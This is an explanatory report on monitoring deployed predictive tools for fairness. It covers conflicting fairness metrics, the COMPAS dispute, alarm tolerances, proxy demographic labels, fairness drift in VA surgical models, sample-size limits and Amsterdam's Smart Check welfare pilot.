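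Hospitals often fail to make anyone clearly accountable for a tool, according to Joyce and colleagues. Duke Health, where Economou works, gives each tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Some organisations share responsibility between a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. Duke's dashboards also count reported problems by severity, tool and location, which can reveal faults that nobody designed a metric for.

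Owners also need to know in advance how they will respond to an alarm. In the radiology platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), a model that breaches a threshold goes back for testing in silent mode, where it runs without affecting care. If the problem remains, the team restores an earlier version. Joyce and colleagues recommend also preparing a substitute workflow so that switching off a tool does not disrupt care.

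Staff time can cost much more than computing. Stanford pays about $1,500 a month for the language models behind ChatEHR's chat window, or $0.16 per question. Shah and colleagues value a doctor's time at $120 an hour. At that rate, having a doctor review 400 charts a month, at ten minutes each, would cost $8,000. Joining records and investigating alarms would add to that cost.

Censinet recommends spending 10–15% of an AI budget on monitoring and managing cyber risk. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, most health systems still lack the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. Joyce and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the risk, with user feedback and occasional reviews for low-risk tools and closer monitoring for those that could seriously harm patients.

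## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

A fairness gap is the difference in a metric between two groups, so a tool can look fair by one metric and unfair by another. Some of these conflicts are unavoidable when the outcome is more common in one group. An organisation that sets up a fairness dashboard therefore has to decide which kinds of unfairness matter most.

### Four definitions

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y = 1 means the outcome happened, Ŷ = 1 means the tool raised an alert, and S is the risk score the alert is based on. The vertical bar means "given", so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that gets an alert.

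- Demographic parity means that both groups get alerts at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). The matching complaint is that a fraud tool picks out people of one nationality more often than others.
- Equalized odds means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in both groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and y = 0. The complaint may be that the tool misses more of one group's sick patients, or that it wrongly accuses more of one group's honest claimants. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that covers only the true positive rate.
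- Predictive parity means that alerts are right equally often: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b). The complaint is that an alert about one group is more likely to be false.
- Calibration within groups means that the scores are calibrated for each group separately: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s. The complaint is that patients with a score of 30% have a real risk of 30% in one group and 45% in another.

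Demographic parity is the only one of the four metrics that doesn't use the outcome. If one group gets sepsis twice as often as another, a hospital that sends alerts at equal rates for both will either miss cases in the first group or raise needless alarms in the second.

An Epic model for detecting sepsis in children had a lower true positive rate for Black children than for other children. Researchers tested it on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, and it detected 36% of the 189 sepsis cases overall but only 22% of those among Black children, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. The overall figure includes Black children, so the gap between them and other children must be wider than 14 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise with so few cases.

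Predictive parity and calibration are easy to confuse, but a tool can have one without the other. Suppose a hospital uses perfectly calibrated risk scores and sends an alert for any score above 40%. In group A, half of the flagged patients have a risk of 50% and half 70%, so 60% of the alerts are right. In group B, every flagged patient has a risk of 50%, so only half of the alerts are right. The tool lacks predictive parity even though a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

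### How the conflict arises

In this invented example, a tool has the same true positive rate (TPR) and positive predictive value (PPV) in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| True alerts (TPR 60%) | 120 | 60 |
| All alerts (PPV 50%) | 240 | 120 |
| False alerts | 120 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 800 | 900 |
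| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

A person in group A who will never have the outcome is more than twice as likely to get an alert as a similar person in group B. The gap follows from the other numbers. If a share p of N people have the outcome, the tool catches TPR × pN of them. For every true alert there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alerts, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

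FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group A this is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 15%, and for group B it is 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7%. Both groups have the same PPV and TPR, so only the first factor differs, and it depends only on how common the outcome is.

The organisation could lower the alert threshold for group B until its false positive rate was also 15%, which would mean 135 false alerts. Suppose the lower threshold also caught 15 more real cases. Then 75 of the 210 alerts in group B would be right, or 36%, compared with 50% in group A. The true positive rates would no longer match, at 75% in group B and 60% in group A. Raising the threshold for group A instead would reduce its false alerts but miss more of its real cases.

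A more accurate tool would narrow the gap without this trade-off. If 80% of alerts were correct in both groups and the true positive rate stayed at 60%, the false positive rates would be 3.8% and 1.7%. The gap would shrink from 8.3 percentage points to 2.1.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is commercial software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges in Broward County, Florida, saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores with defendants' records over the next two years. These are the results when a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, counts as an alert:

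| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Scored medium or high | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica complained about false positives. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been scored medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) that the scores were fair because they were about equally reliable for both groups. About 60% of defendants scored medium or high risk reoffended, whatever their race.

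ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct. ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended and risks being held in jail, while Northpointe's matters to a judge deciding how far to trust a score. "Reoffended" here means that a new offence was recorded, which depends partly on whom the police arrest.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) using the formula above. If the outcome is more common in one group and predictive parity holds, the two groups cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, unless the tool makes no false alerts or correctly identifies no cases.

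The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from the difference in reoffending rates. Suppose the tool had met Northpointe's standard exactly, with a positive predictive value of 61% for both races, and had also had a true positive rate of 62% for both. These values are roughly midway between the real figures for the two races. The false positive rates would still have been 42% and 26%, so 16 points of the actual 21-point gap would have remained.

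### What the impossibility results prove

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required calibration within groups and two kinds of balance: the average score should be the same in both groups for people who have the outcome, and also for people who do not.

Simple algebra shows when all three conditions can hold. Let u be the average score for people with the outcome and v the average for people without it, in both groups. In a group where a share p has the outcome, the average score is pu + (1 − p)v. Calibration requires this average to equal p, so pu + (1 − p)v = p. If the outcome is more common in one group than the other, the equation must hold for two different values of p, and the only solution is u = 1 and v = 0. The tool would have to give a score of 100%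 to everyone who has the outcome and 0% to everyone else. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if one of these two exceptions nearly holds.

These theorems apply only to particular combinations of conditions, so they do not excuse every gap, though they are sometimes used that way. Groups A and B above have the same true positive rate despite different outcome rates, so Epic's model did not mathematically have to miss more sepsis in Black children. An organisation can also choose which condition to give up, because the theorems do not determine that. They also take the outcome rates as given, so if the records exaggerate how often one group reoffends, a tool can meet a fairness condition on paper while treating that group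 unfairly.

### Turning a definition into an alarm

A definition becomes an alarm when someone sets a tolerance, usually written ε, for the largest acceptable gap. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, describe a free tool that checks such rules as data arrive. Its rule for demographic parity raises an alarm when

|P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| > ε

where A = 1 means that a person got the decision in question.

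They also wrote a rule for true positive rates and ran it on the COMPAS data. The software stores each defendant's group and score for two years. When a defendant reoffends, it updates the share of reoffenders in that group who had scored above 6. Once a day it subtracts the lowest share from the highest and raises an alarm if the difference is more than 10 percentage points. The dashboard marks each alarm with a red bar.

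This rule would not detect the gap that ProPublica complained about, because it leaves out false positives. Equalized odds requires comparing both true positive and false positive rates, but the short example in the paper's introduction gives a formula for true positives and code that compares only false positive rates. The false positive comparison also takes longer, because a defendant counts as a false positive only after two years without a new offence.

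The choice of rule decides whether anyone hears an alarm. With a tolerance of 10 points, these are the results for the invented groups and for ProPublica's COMPAS figures:

| Metric compared | Groups A and B | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get an alert | 12 points, alarm | 24 points, alarm |
| True positive rate | 0 points, no alarm | 20 points, alarm |
| False positive rate | 8 points, no alarm | 21 points, alarm |
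| Positive predictive value | 0 points, no alarm | 4 points, no alarm |

A tolerance that suits one metric can be useless for another. Only about 3% of the alerts from Epic's children's sepsis model were correct, according to TechTarget, which implies roughly 2,300 alerts, or 1.4% of visits. One group could get false alerts at three times the rate of another, and the difference would still be well under a 10-point tolerance. The gap in true positive rates would exceed that tolerance.

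New or small groups can also trigger alarms by chance. FairMon lets users start each group from an assumed rate, which real cases gradually outweigh. In an older version of the COMPAS rule, every group starts as if 50 of 100 reoffenders had scored high. If three of the first four real reoffenders in a group scored high, the software would calculate 53 / 104, or 51%, instead of 75%. The newer, shorter version of the rule omits this safeguard. Assumed rates also delay justified alarms, because they pull every group towards the same figure.

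### Who chooses the metric, the groups and the tolerance

The choice of metric should depend on who each type of error harms. A missed case of sepsis can kill, so a hospital has good reason to watch true positive rates first. In benefit fraud detection, a false alert harms an honest claimant, so false positive rates matter more. Being listed for extra nursing care is a benefit, so people who needed the care but were left off the list have the strongest complaint.

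Sometimes the available data limit which fairness metrics can be used. Comparing true positive rates in hiring requires knowing which applicants were qualified, including those the company rejected. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, worked with the Spanish job platform InfoJobs, where labelling every applicant by hand was not feasible. The alternative was to use an algorithm's matching scores as a stand-in for being qualified. If those scores undervalue older applicants, fewer older applicants count as qualified, and the true positive rates may look fair despite the bias.

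Fairness metrics usually compare groups defined by race, sex or age. Michael Colacci, a doctor who studies bias in clinical models, argues in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unequal outcomes* that researchers should look at more social characteristics and at how they overlap. A tool can treat women and Black patients fairly on average and still fail Black women. For a tool that marks essays, the most important division may be between native and non-native speakers.

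An organisation also has to choose how to combine results from different firms. Suppose women are 15 percentage points less likely than men to get an interview at three small firms with 100 applicants in total, and equally likely at one large firm with 900. Weighting by applicants gives an average gap of 1.5 points, while counting each firm equally gives 11.3. He et al. recommend showing both, because weighting by applicants can hide discrimination at several small firms when a large one has no gap.

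There is no generally accepted limit on how much a metric may differ between groups. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) defines algorithmic bias as performance that "varies meaningfully" between social groups, which leaves each organisation to decide what is meaningful. US employers often use the 80% rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Because the rule uses a ratio, the same 12-point gap can pass or fail depending on the rates. Selection rates of 24% and 12% fail (12 / 24 = 50%), while rates of 88% and 76% pass (76 / 88 = 86%).

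EU law has no such number. A court looks at the circumstances, including whether the employer had a legitimate aim and used proportionate means, so whether a gap is within tolerance does not determine whether it is legal. He and colleagues treat their thresholds as flags for further investigation. They found suitable thresholds so hard to set that the platform could not immediately use the dashboard for automatic alerts.

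In practice, the people who run the system make most of these choices. Developers, product managers and company lawyers helped write the industry requirements for the InfoJobs dashboard, but the paper does not mention job applicants among them. Applicants might have chosen differently, because a wrong rejection harms them. At a minimum, an organisation can write down its metric, groups and tolerance before it sees the results, so that nobody can later pick the combination that makes the system look fairest.

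### CHARTwatch by patient group

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal care, because staff may respond differently to the same alert. *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2025) examined both error rates and care for CHARTwatch, an early-warning system in Toronto. The study compared patients treated between late 2020 and mid-2022 with patients from before the launch. To make the two groups more comparable, the researchers calculated which of the earlier patients would have been classed as high risk, and weighted the groups to resemble each other.

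The model's true positive rate was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Its false positive rate was higher among the oldest patients, so an older patient who was going to recover was more likely than a younger one to get a needless alert. This is as expected from the formula above, since older patients are more likely to die or need intensive care.

After the launch, staff recorded vital signs more often in all groups and prescribed more antibiotics. The largest difference between groups was in code status orders, which record whether a patient wants resuscitation. The share of patients with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5% among homeless patients but did not change significantly among other patients.

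This may be an improvement, because the hospital's protocol is for staff to discuss the goals of care with high-risk patients, and they may previously have skipped this with homeless people. But the number of orders doesn't measure whether the conversations were good, or whether staff were quicker to suggest limits on treatment when the patient was homeless. Clinicians who did not treat these patients would have to read the notes to find out.

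Deaths among patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTwatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a similar drop in the hospital's main evaluation, with 26% fewer unexpected deaths. Within each group, Colacci's team found no statistically significant change in deaths after correcting for the number of tests. With so few deaths in each group, these results cannot show whether all groups benefited equally. The comparison was also not randomised, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the fall.

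The researchers had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts, so they could not tell, for instance, whether doctors dismissed more alerts about some groups than others. They also had no reliable records of race, gender identity or language.

### When nobody recorded the group

A model can treat racial groups differently even when race is left out of the records. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, report that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Without race or ethnicity labels, the hospital cannot measure any resulting gap between groups.

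One substitute is a label for the patient's neighbourhood, which Colacci's team used in place of race and income. Such labels usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a tool catches 40% of cases among minority patients and 60% among others. If minority patients make up 60% of patients in one type of neighbourhood and 20% in the other, the tool will catch 48% of cases in the first and 56% in the second. The 20-point gap would appear as 8 points, too small to trigger an alarm set at 10.

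Analysts can also estimate a person's race from a surname and an address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described such a method in 2014 for checking loans where the lender had not recorded race. Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White. An applicant with that surname lives in an area with 1% of the Black population and 3% of the White population. Multiplying the surname and area percentages gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for White, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 33%.

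The errors in these estimates are systematic. The method tends to misclassify Black applicants in mostly White areas as White, and those applicants may also have higher incomes than other Black applicants. If they are more likely to get loans, removing them from the Black group lowers its apparent approval rate and exaggerates the gap. In other circumstances, the errors can hide a gap.

Even recorded labels can be wrong. Canadian hospitals have had to code homelessness since 2018. According to *Opportunities to Enhance Coding of Homelessness in Canadian Hospital Administrative Data* (Richard, 2025), the codes miss 25% of cases, and two thirds of the patients they identify are not currently homeless. If those patients fare about as well as other housed patients, a comparison based on the codes would show at most a third of the real gap. A hospital can check its labels against an outside list.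 *Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness* took a random sample of people who had used homeless services in Washington, DC, and looked for any mention of homelessness in their records at one hospital.

Asking people for their demographic details avoids guesswork, but those who decline may differ from those who answer. *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model* (Byrd, 2023) tested an Epic warning score for hospital patients and found that bias measures were 19.0% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. A dashboard that dropped these patients would have left out some of the people the model served badly.

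A low response rate can make a figure almost meaningless. Suppose 40% of disabled applicants disclose their disability, and half of those get interviews. The interview rate among all disabled applicants could be from 20%, if none of those who didn't disclose got one, to 80%, if all of them did.

### An encrypted design for hiring

Job applicants have a particular reason not to answer demographic questions, because they may fear that their answers will count against them. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation without explicit and freely given consent, and applicants can hardly consent freely if they don't feel free to refuse a prospective employer. The EU's AI Act has an exception for detecting bias, but He and colleagues, writing before the Act's 2026 amendment, concluded that it covered only a system's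 development, not its later monitoring.

Their solution is to have an independent third party, such as a research centre, collect the answers. It then uses multi-party computation, a way for organisations to calculate a joint result without showing each other their data:

1. The applicant follows a link to the third party's website and may give details such as ethnicity. The third party turns the answer into a number, say 2. If the applicant declines, it uses −1.
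2. It picks a random number, say 5,831, and splits the answer into two shares. The company gets 5,833 and the third party keeps −5,831. It then deletes the original answer and the random number.
3. The two shares add up to 2, but neither reveals the answer alone. The company cannot even tell whether the applicant answered.
4. The two organisations run an encrypted calculation that adds the shares, checks which group each applicant belongs to, and combines this with the company's record of who advanced. Applicants coded −1 are left out.
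5. The dashboard shows only the totals for each group, with confidence intervals.

The design still requires trust in the third party, which sees each answer before splitting it, and in the two organisations, which could recover every answer by pooling their shares. Totals can also reveal individuals' answers. If a job had only one successful applicant and the dashboard showed that a disabled applicant had succeeded, the company would know that this person was disabled. Minimum group sizes, which He and colleagues recommend for statistical reasons, would also help prevent this.

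According to the paper's legal analysis, applicants should be asked only after they learn the result, so that they need not fear their answer will affect it. In the protocol as described, however, they go to the third party's website as soon as they apply. Waiting makes consent freer, but rejected applicants may then be less willing to help.

InfoJobs tested the calculation on 1,778,532 applications that 687,638 people made between January and June 2024. It took about 46 minutes, fast enough for daily monitoring. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues. But the trial used only age and gender, which many users had already given the platform, and InfoJobs acted as the third party itself. The trial therefore showed that the calculation works at scale, but it did not test whether applicants would trust an outside organisation with their ethnicity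 or health data, or whether those who did would be typical of other applicants.

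## Detecting unfairness that appears after deployment

A tool can pass a fairness test at launch and become unfair later, because illnesses, treatments and record-keeping change, and may change more for one group than for another. Researchers call this fairness drift. To detect it, an organisation has to keep recalculating the gaps between groups, and it needs enough cases from the smaller group to tell a real change from chance. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

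### Ten years of surgical risk scores

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 1,739,666 surgical cases from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. One model predicted death within 30 days of surgery, another unplanned readmission and the third pneumonia. Their inputs excluded race and resembled those of the American College of Surgeons' calculator for explaining risks to patients. The researchers trained the models on cases from 2013, then scored cases from 2014 to 2023 and compared the results by race and sex for each quarter. Because they used past records, the study covers changes in patients and data but not changes in how staff respond to the models' advice.

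Some gaps already existed in the 2013 test data. The share of cases the pneumonia model caught was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men (95% confidence interval 1 to 34), and the share the readmission model caught was 14 points lower (7 to 22). Yet all three models were 9 to 13 points more accurate overall for women. Complications were rarer among women, and the models raised fewer false alarms for them, which increased overall accuracy more than the missed cases reduced it.

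Over the next ten years, all three models became less accurate, and the accuracy gap between women and men widened in each. The pneumonia model also developed a racial gap, because its accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. The readmission model had the largest overall decline, but its racial gaps stayed stable. Overall accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to which model was becoming less fair.

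### What the updates did

The researchers also ran a second version of each model, which a program recalibrated whenever its predictions got worse:

1. The program kept a running curve of how predicted risks compared with actual outcomes, and adjusted it as new cases arrived.
2. A drift detector called Adwin (short for adaptive windowing) followed the size of the calibration error. Adwin keeps a window of recent cases and compares the older part with the newer part. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, it drops the older cases. The researchers set it to raise an alarm only when the error grew.
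3. After an alarm, the program used the remaining recent cases to choose a repair. It could leave the model alone, shift all the risks up or down, rescale them along a straight line, or fit a more flexible curve. It preferred the smallest change that worked.

Every step used the whole population, which is the usual practice in hospitals. Women made up 9% of the cases, so a 5-point rise in their average error, with no change for men, would have raised the overall error by less than half a point.

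| Model | Recalibrations | Accuracy gap between women and men without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 6 | Widened | Stayed near its starting size |
| Death | 2 | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Widened | Widened about as much |

Updates also did not close the racial gap in the pneumonia model, although they improved the model's accuracy for both Black and White patients. The paper's discussion credits the updates with narrowing the gap somewhat, but its statistical test showed no improvement.

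The same pneumonia model showed a different pattern when fairness was measured by calibration. Without updates, the calibration error stayed stable for women and grew for men, so the gap between them narrowed. Updates reduced the error more for men than for women, which left a wider gap than in the model without updates. By this measure, the model without updates was fairer only because it had become worse for men. A fairness dashboard therefore needs to show each group's figure as well as the gap.

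Davis and colleagues think the updates helped men more because men dominated the data. As a hypothetical example, if 90% of patients were men and an update shifted everyone's predicted risk by the average error, the size of that shift would depend mostly on the errors for men.

| | Error for men | Error for women | Gap in size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both too high | 2 points too high | 4 points too high | 2.0 |
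| After lowering all risks by 2.2 points | 0.2 too low | 1.8 too high | 1.6 |
| Opposite errors | 2 points too high | 2 points too low | 0.0 |
| After lowering all risks by 1.6 points | 0.4 too high | 3.6 too low | 3.2 |

The first update helps both groups and narrows the gap a little. The second nearly fixes the predictions for men but makes those for women much worse. Under both updates, a man and a woman who started with the same score still have the same score afterwards, so neither update can correct a difference between them. Accuracy gaps can still change because lowering all the scores moves some patients below the alert threshold, and one group may have more patients just above it.

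*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) warns that retraining a model from scratch or on new data can also make it lose what it had learned about rare conditions or small groups of patients. The Veterans Affairs study did not test this risk because its updates only rescaled the models' scores.

### Too few cases to see a gap

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its tool catches 80% of cases in one group and only 70% in another. The usual approximate formula for the number of actual cases needed in each group is:

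n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists (80% power). Here n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. Only patients who have the outcome count towards this number. If the smaller group supplies 100 patients a month and 2% of them have the outcome, the hospital gets two such patients a month and needs about twelve years to reach 290.

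The wait is shorter if the other group is so large that its rate is known almost exactly. By the same formula, the smaller group then needs about 165 cases, which would take seven years to collect, and the tool would probably be obsolete by then.

False alarms can be studied much sooner because nearly all patients are without the outcome and so count toward the false positive rate. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 680 such patients in each group, a number the smaller group reaches in seven months. A hospital could therefore discover that its tool raises too many false alarms about a minority group years before it could discover that the tool misses too many of the group's illnesses, even if the missed illnesses do more harm.

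Even a national health system can have too little data. The Veterans Affairs study included about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, with fewer than 40 deaths, so collecting 290 deaths would take about two years. Native American patients had 11,396 operations in ten years, which would mean about 110 deaths at the overall death rate. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients because the other racial groups were too small.

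### What larger samples give up

Hospitals can detect unfairness sooner by pooling their data. Ten hospitals like the one above would together collect 290 cases in the smaller group in about 15 months, whereas one hospital would need twelve years. But if the tool's true positive rate fell from 80% to 50% at only one of the ten, the pooled rate would fall only to 77%. Pooling is therefore better for detecting a fault in the software itself, which every hospital shares, than a fault in one hospital's data.

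A longer window also delays detection. If the share of cases the tool catches drops from 80% to 60% and stays there for a year, a three-year average will still be about 73%. By the time the average falls to 60%, the tool will have been missing the extra cases for three years.

Shrinkage moves a small group's estimate towards the overall rate, with a stronger pull when the group has fewer cases:

estimate = w × group rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n / (n + k)

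The analyst chooses k, or estimates it from how much groups usually differ. With 24 cases, a group rate of 60%, an overall rate of 80% and k = 50, the group's own rate gets a weight w of 0.32 and the estimate is 73.5%. This prevents many false alarms from small samples, but a real gap of 20 points would appear as 6.5 points. The groups with the least data get the weakest protection, as they do with the assumed starting rates in the FairMon software.

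An organisation can combine small groups into one. If the tool catches 90% of cases in one group and 60% in another of the same size, the combined rate is 75%, and the second group's problem may go unnoticed. Combining makes more sense when the groups share a likely cause of error, such as needing an interpreter, than when they share only their small size.

Dolin and colleagues recommend choosing which cases to label instead of waiting for labels to accumulate. This helps when outcomes are common but nobody records them, though it cannot help a hospital that has only two real cases a month.

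### False alarms from repeated tests

A dashboard may compare several metrics across several pairs of groups. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Overlap between metrics that use the same patients lowers this chance somewhat but does not change the average number of false alarms. The Veterans Affairs researchers reported nine metrics for three models and two pairs of groups, or 54 gaps in total. Testing all of them every quarter at the 5% level would produce an average of 2.7 false alarms per quarter if no real gaps existed. The researchers used a stricter 1% level for their trends but did not otherwise correct for the number of tests.

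The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests must meet a level of 0.25%. That raises the sample needed for the 80% and 70% example from 290 cases per group to about 550, and the wait from 12 years to 23. An alternative is to confirm each alarm with a fresh batch of data. With 20 independent tests, the chance that any of them gives a false alarm twice in a row is only about 5%. But if each batch has an 80% chance of revealing a real gap, both will reveal it only 64% of the time.

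Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods suit a large dashboard whose staff can investigate a few false alarms, as long as most alarms are real.

Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, instead of whether it has fallen at all. The same approach works for gaps between groups but needs more data. If the tolerance is 5 points and the real gap is 10, the test has to detect a difference of only 5 points, which takes about four times as many cases as testing for any gap at all.

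### Guarantees that hold at every moment

Many dashboards recalculate a running average as each case arrives, and staff look whenever they like. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for one look. If staff check accumulating data 20 times at equal intervals and raise an alarm whenever the interval excludes the expected value, the chance of a false alarm is about 25%, and it approaches 100% if they keep checking indefinitely.

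*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. A pointwise sound monitor gives an interval that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment. A uniformly sound monitor gives a series of intervals, with a 95% chance that all of them, including future ones, contain the true value. Staff can therefore check a uniformly sound monitor after every case and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

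For a proportion based on n cases, a pointwise interval that works for any true rate extends this far on either side of the estimate:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the permitted chance of error, 0.05 for a 95% interval. The simplest way to get a guarantee for every moment is to divide δ among all the moments, giving the nth case a share of δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²). These shares add up to δ even if the monitor runs forever. Replacing δ with δₙ in the formula gives wider intervals:

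| Cases | Valid at one chosen moment | Valid at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 13.6 points | ± 25.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 4.3 points | ± 9.5 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1.4 points | ± 3.4 points |

The second monitor detects unfairness more slowly because it needs about 5,800 cases, instead of 1,000, to narrow the interval to ± 4.3 points. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this delay by dividing time into longer and longer stretches and allotting a share of the permitted error to each stretch instead of to each case. The extra width then grows in proportion to √(log log n) instead of √(log n). Between a thousand cases and a million, √(log log n) rises by 17% and √(log n) by 41%.

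The experiments tested only the pointwise version of the monitors, in simulated lending and college admissions. When all the relevant variables were observable, the monitor updated its estimate in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and its estimates centred on the true values. It did far worse in a lending simulation with hidden variables, such as whether a borrower would repay. After about 700 million steps, the interval for the gap in approval rates still covered every possible value. Narrowing the error to 10 points would have taken about a trillion observations, largely because the method required very cautious assumptions about how long one event could influence later ones.

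The method is "static", as the title says, because it estimates a long-run average for a system whose behaviour does not change. This makes it slow to show fairness drift. If a lender treats two groups equally for 10,000 applications and then develops a 10-point gap, the average gap after another 1,000 applications is only 0.9 points. Detecting drift requires a method that discards old data, as Adwin does, which leaves fewer cases to analyse.

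### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check passed a fairness test before launch, but the test did not predict the results in live use. The city began designing the tool in 2019 to advise staff which welfare applications to investigate. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

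Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so the city wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly across groups. It measured the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags divided by the group's total size.

Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and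 Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among applications that did not deserve investigation. In tests, this almost eliminated the gap between the two groups but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that Amsterdam tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live welfare applications in 2023. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

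The city's accounts are more favourable. The Algorithm Register entry still lists more equal treatment and better detection among the tool's advantages, but those claims are based on tests run before the pilot. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot results as positive on the chosen metrics and attributes the end of the project to the city council's concerns. The investigation's figures are hard to dismiss because city staff calculated them by running the journalists' tests on the real data. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, told Pulitzer Center that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

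The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, but nobody has shown that this caused the reversal.

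Chance may have contributed too. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from just below zero to about 7 percentage points. With more wrongful flags, the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence that the gap was not due to chance. A longer pilot could have settled the question. De Koning wanted about 12 more months, but more applicants would have faced needless investigations during that time.

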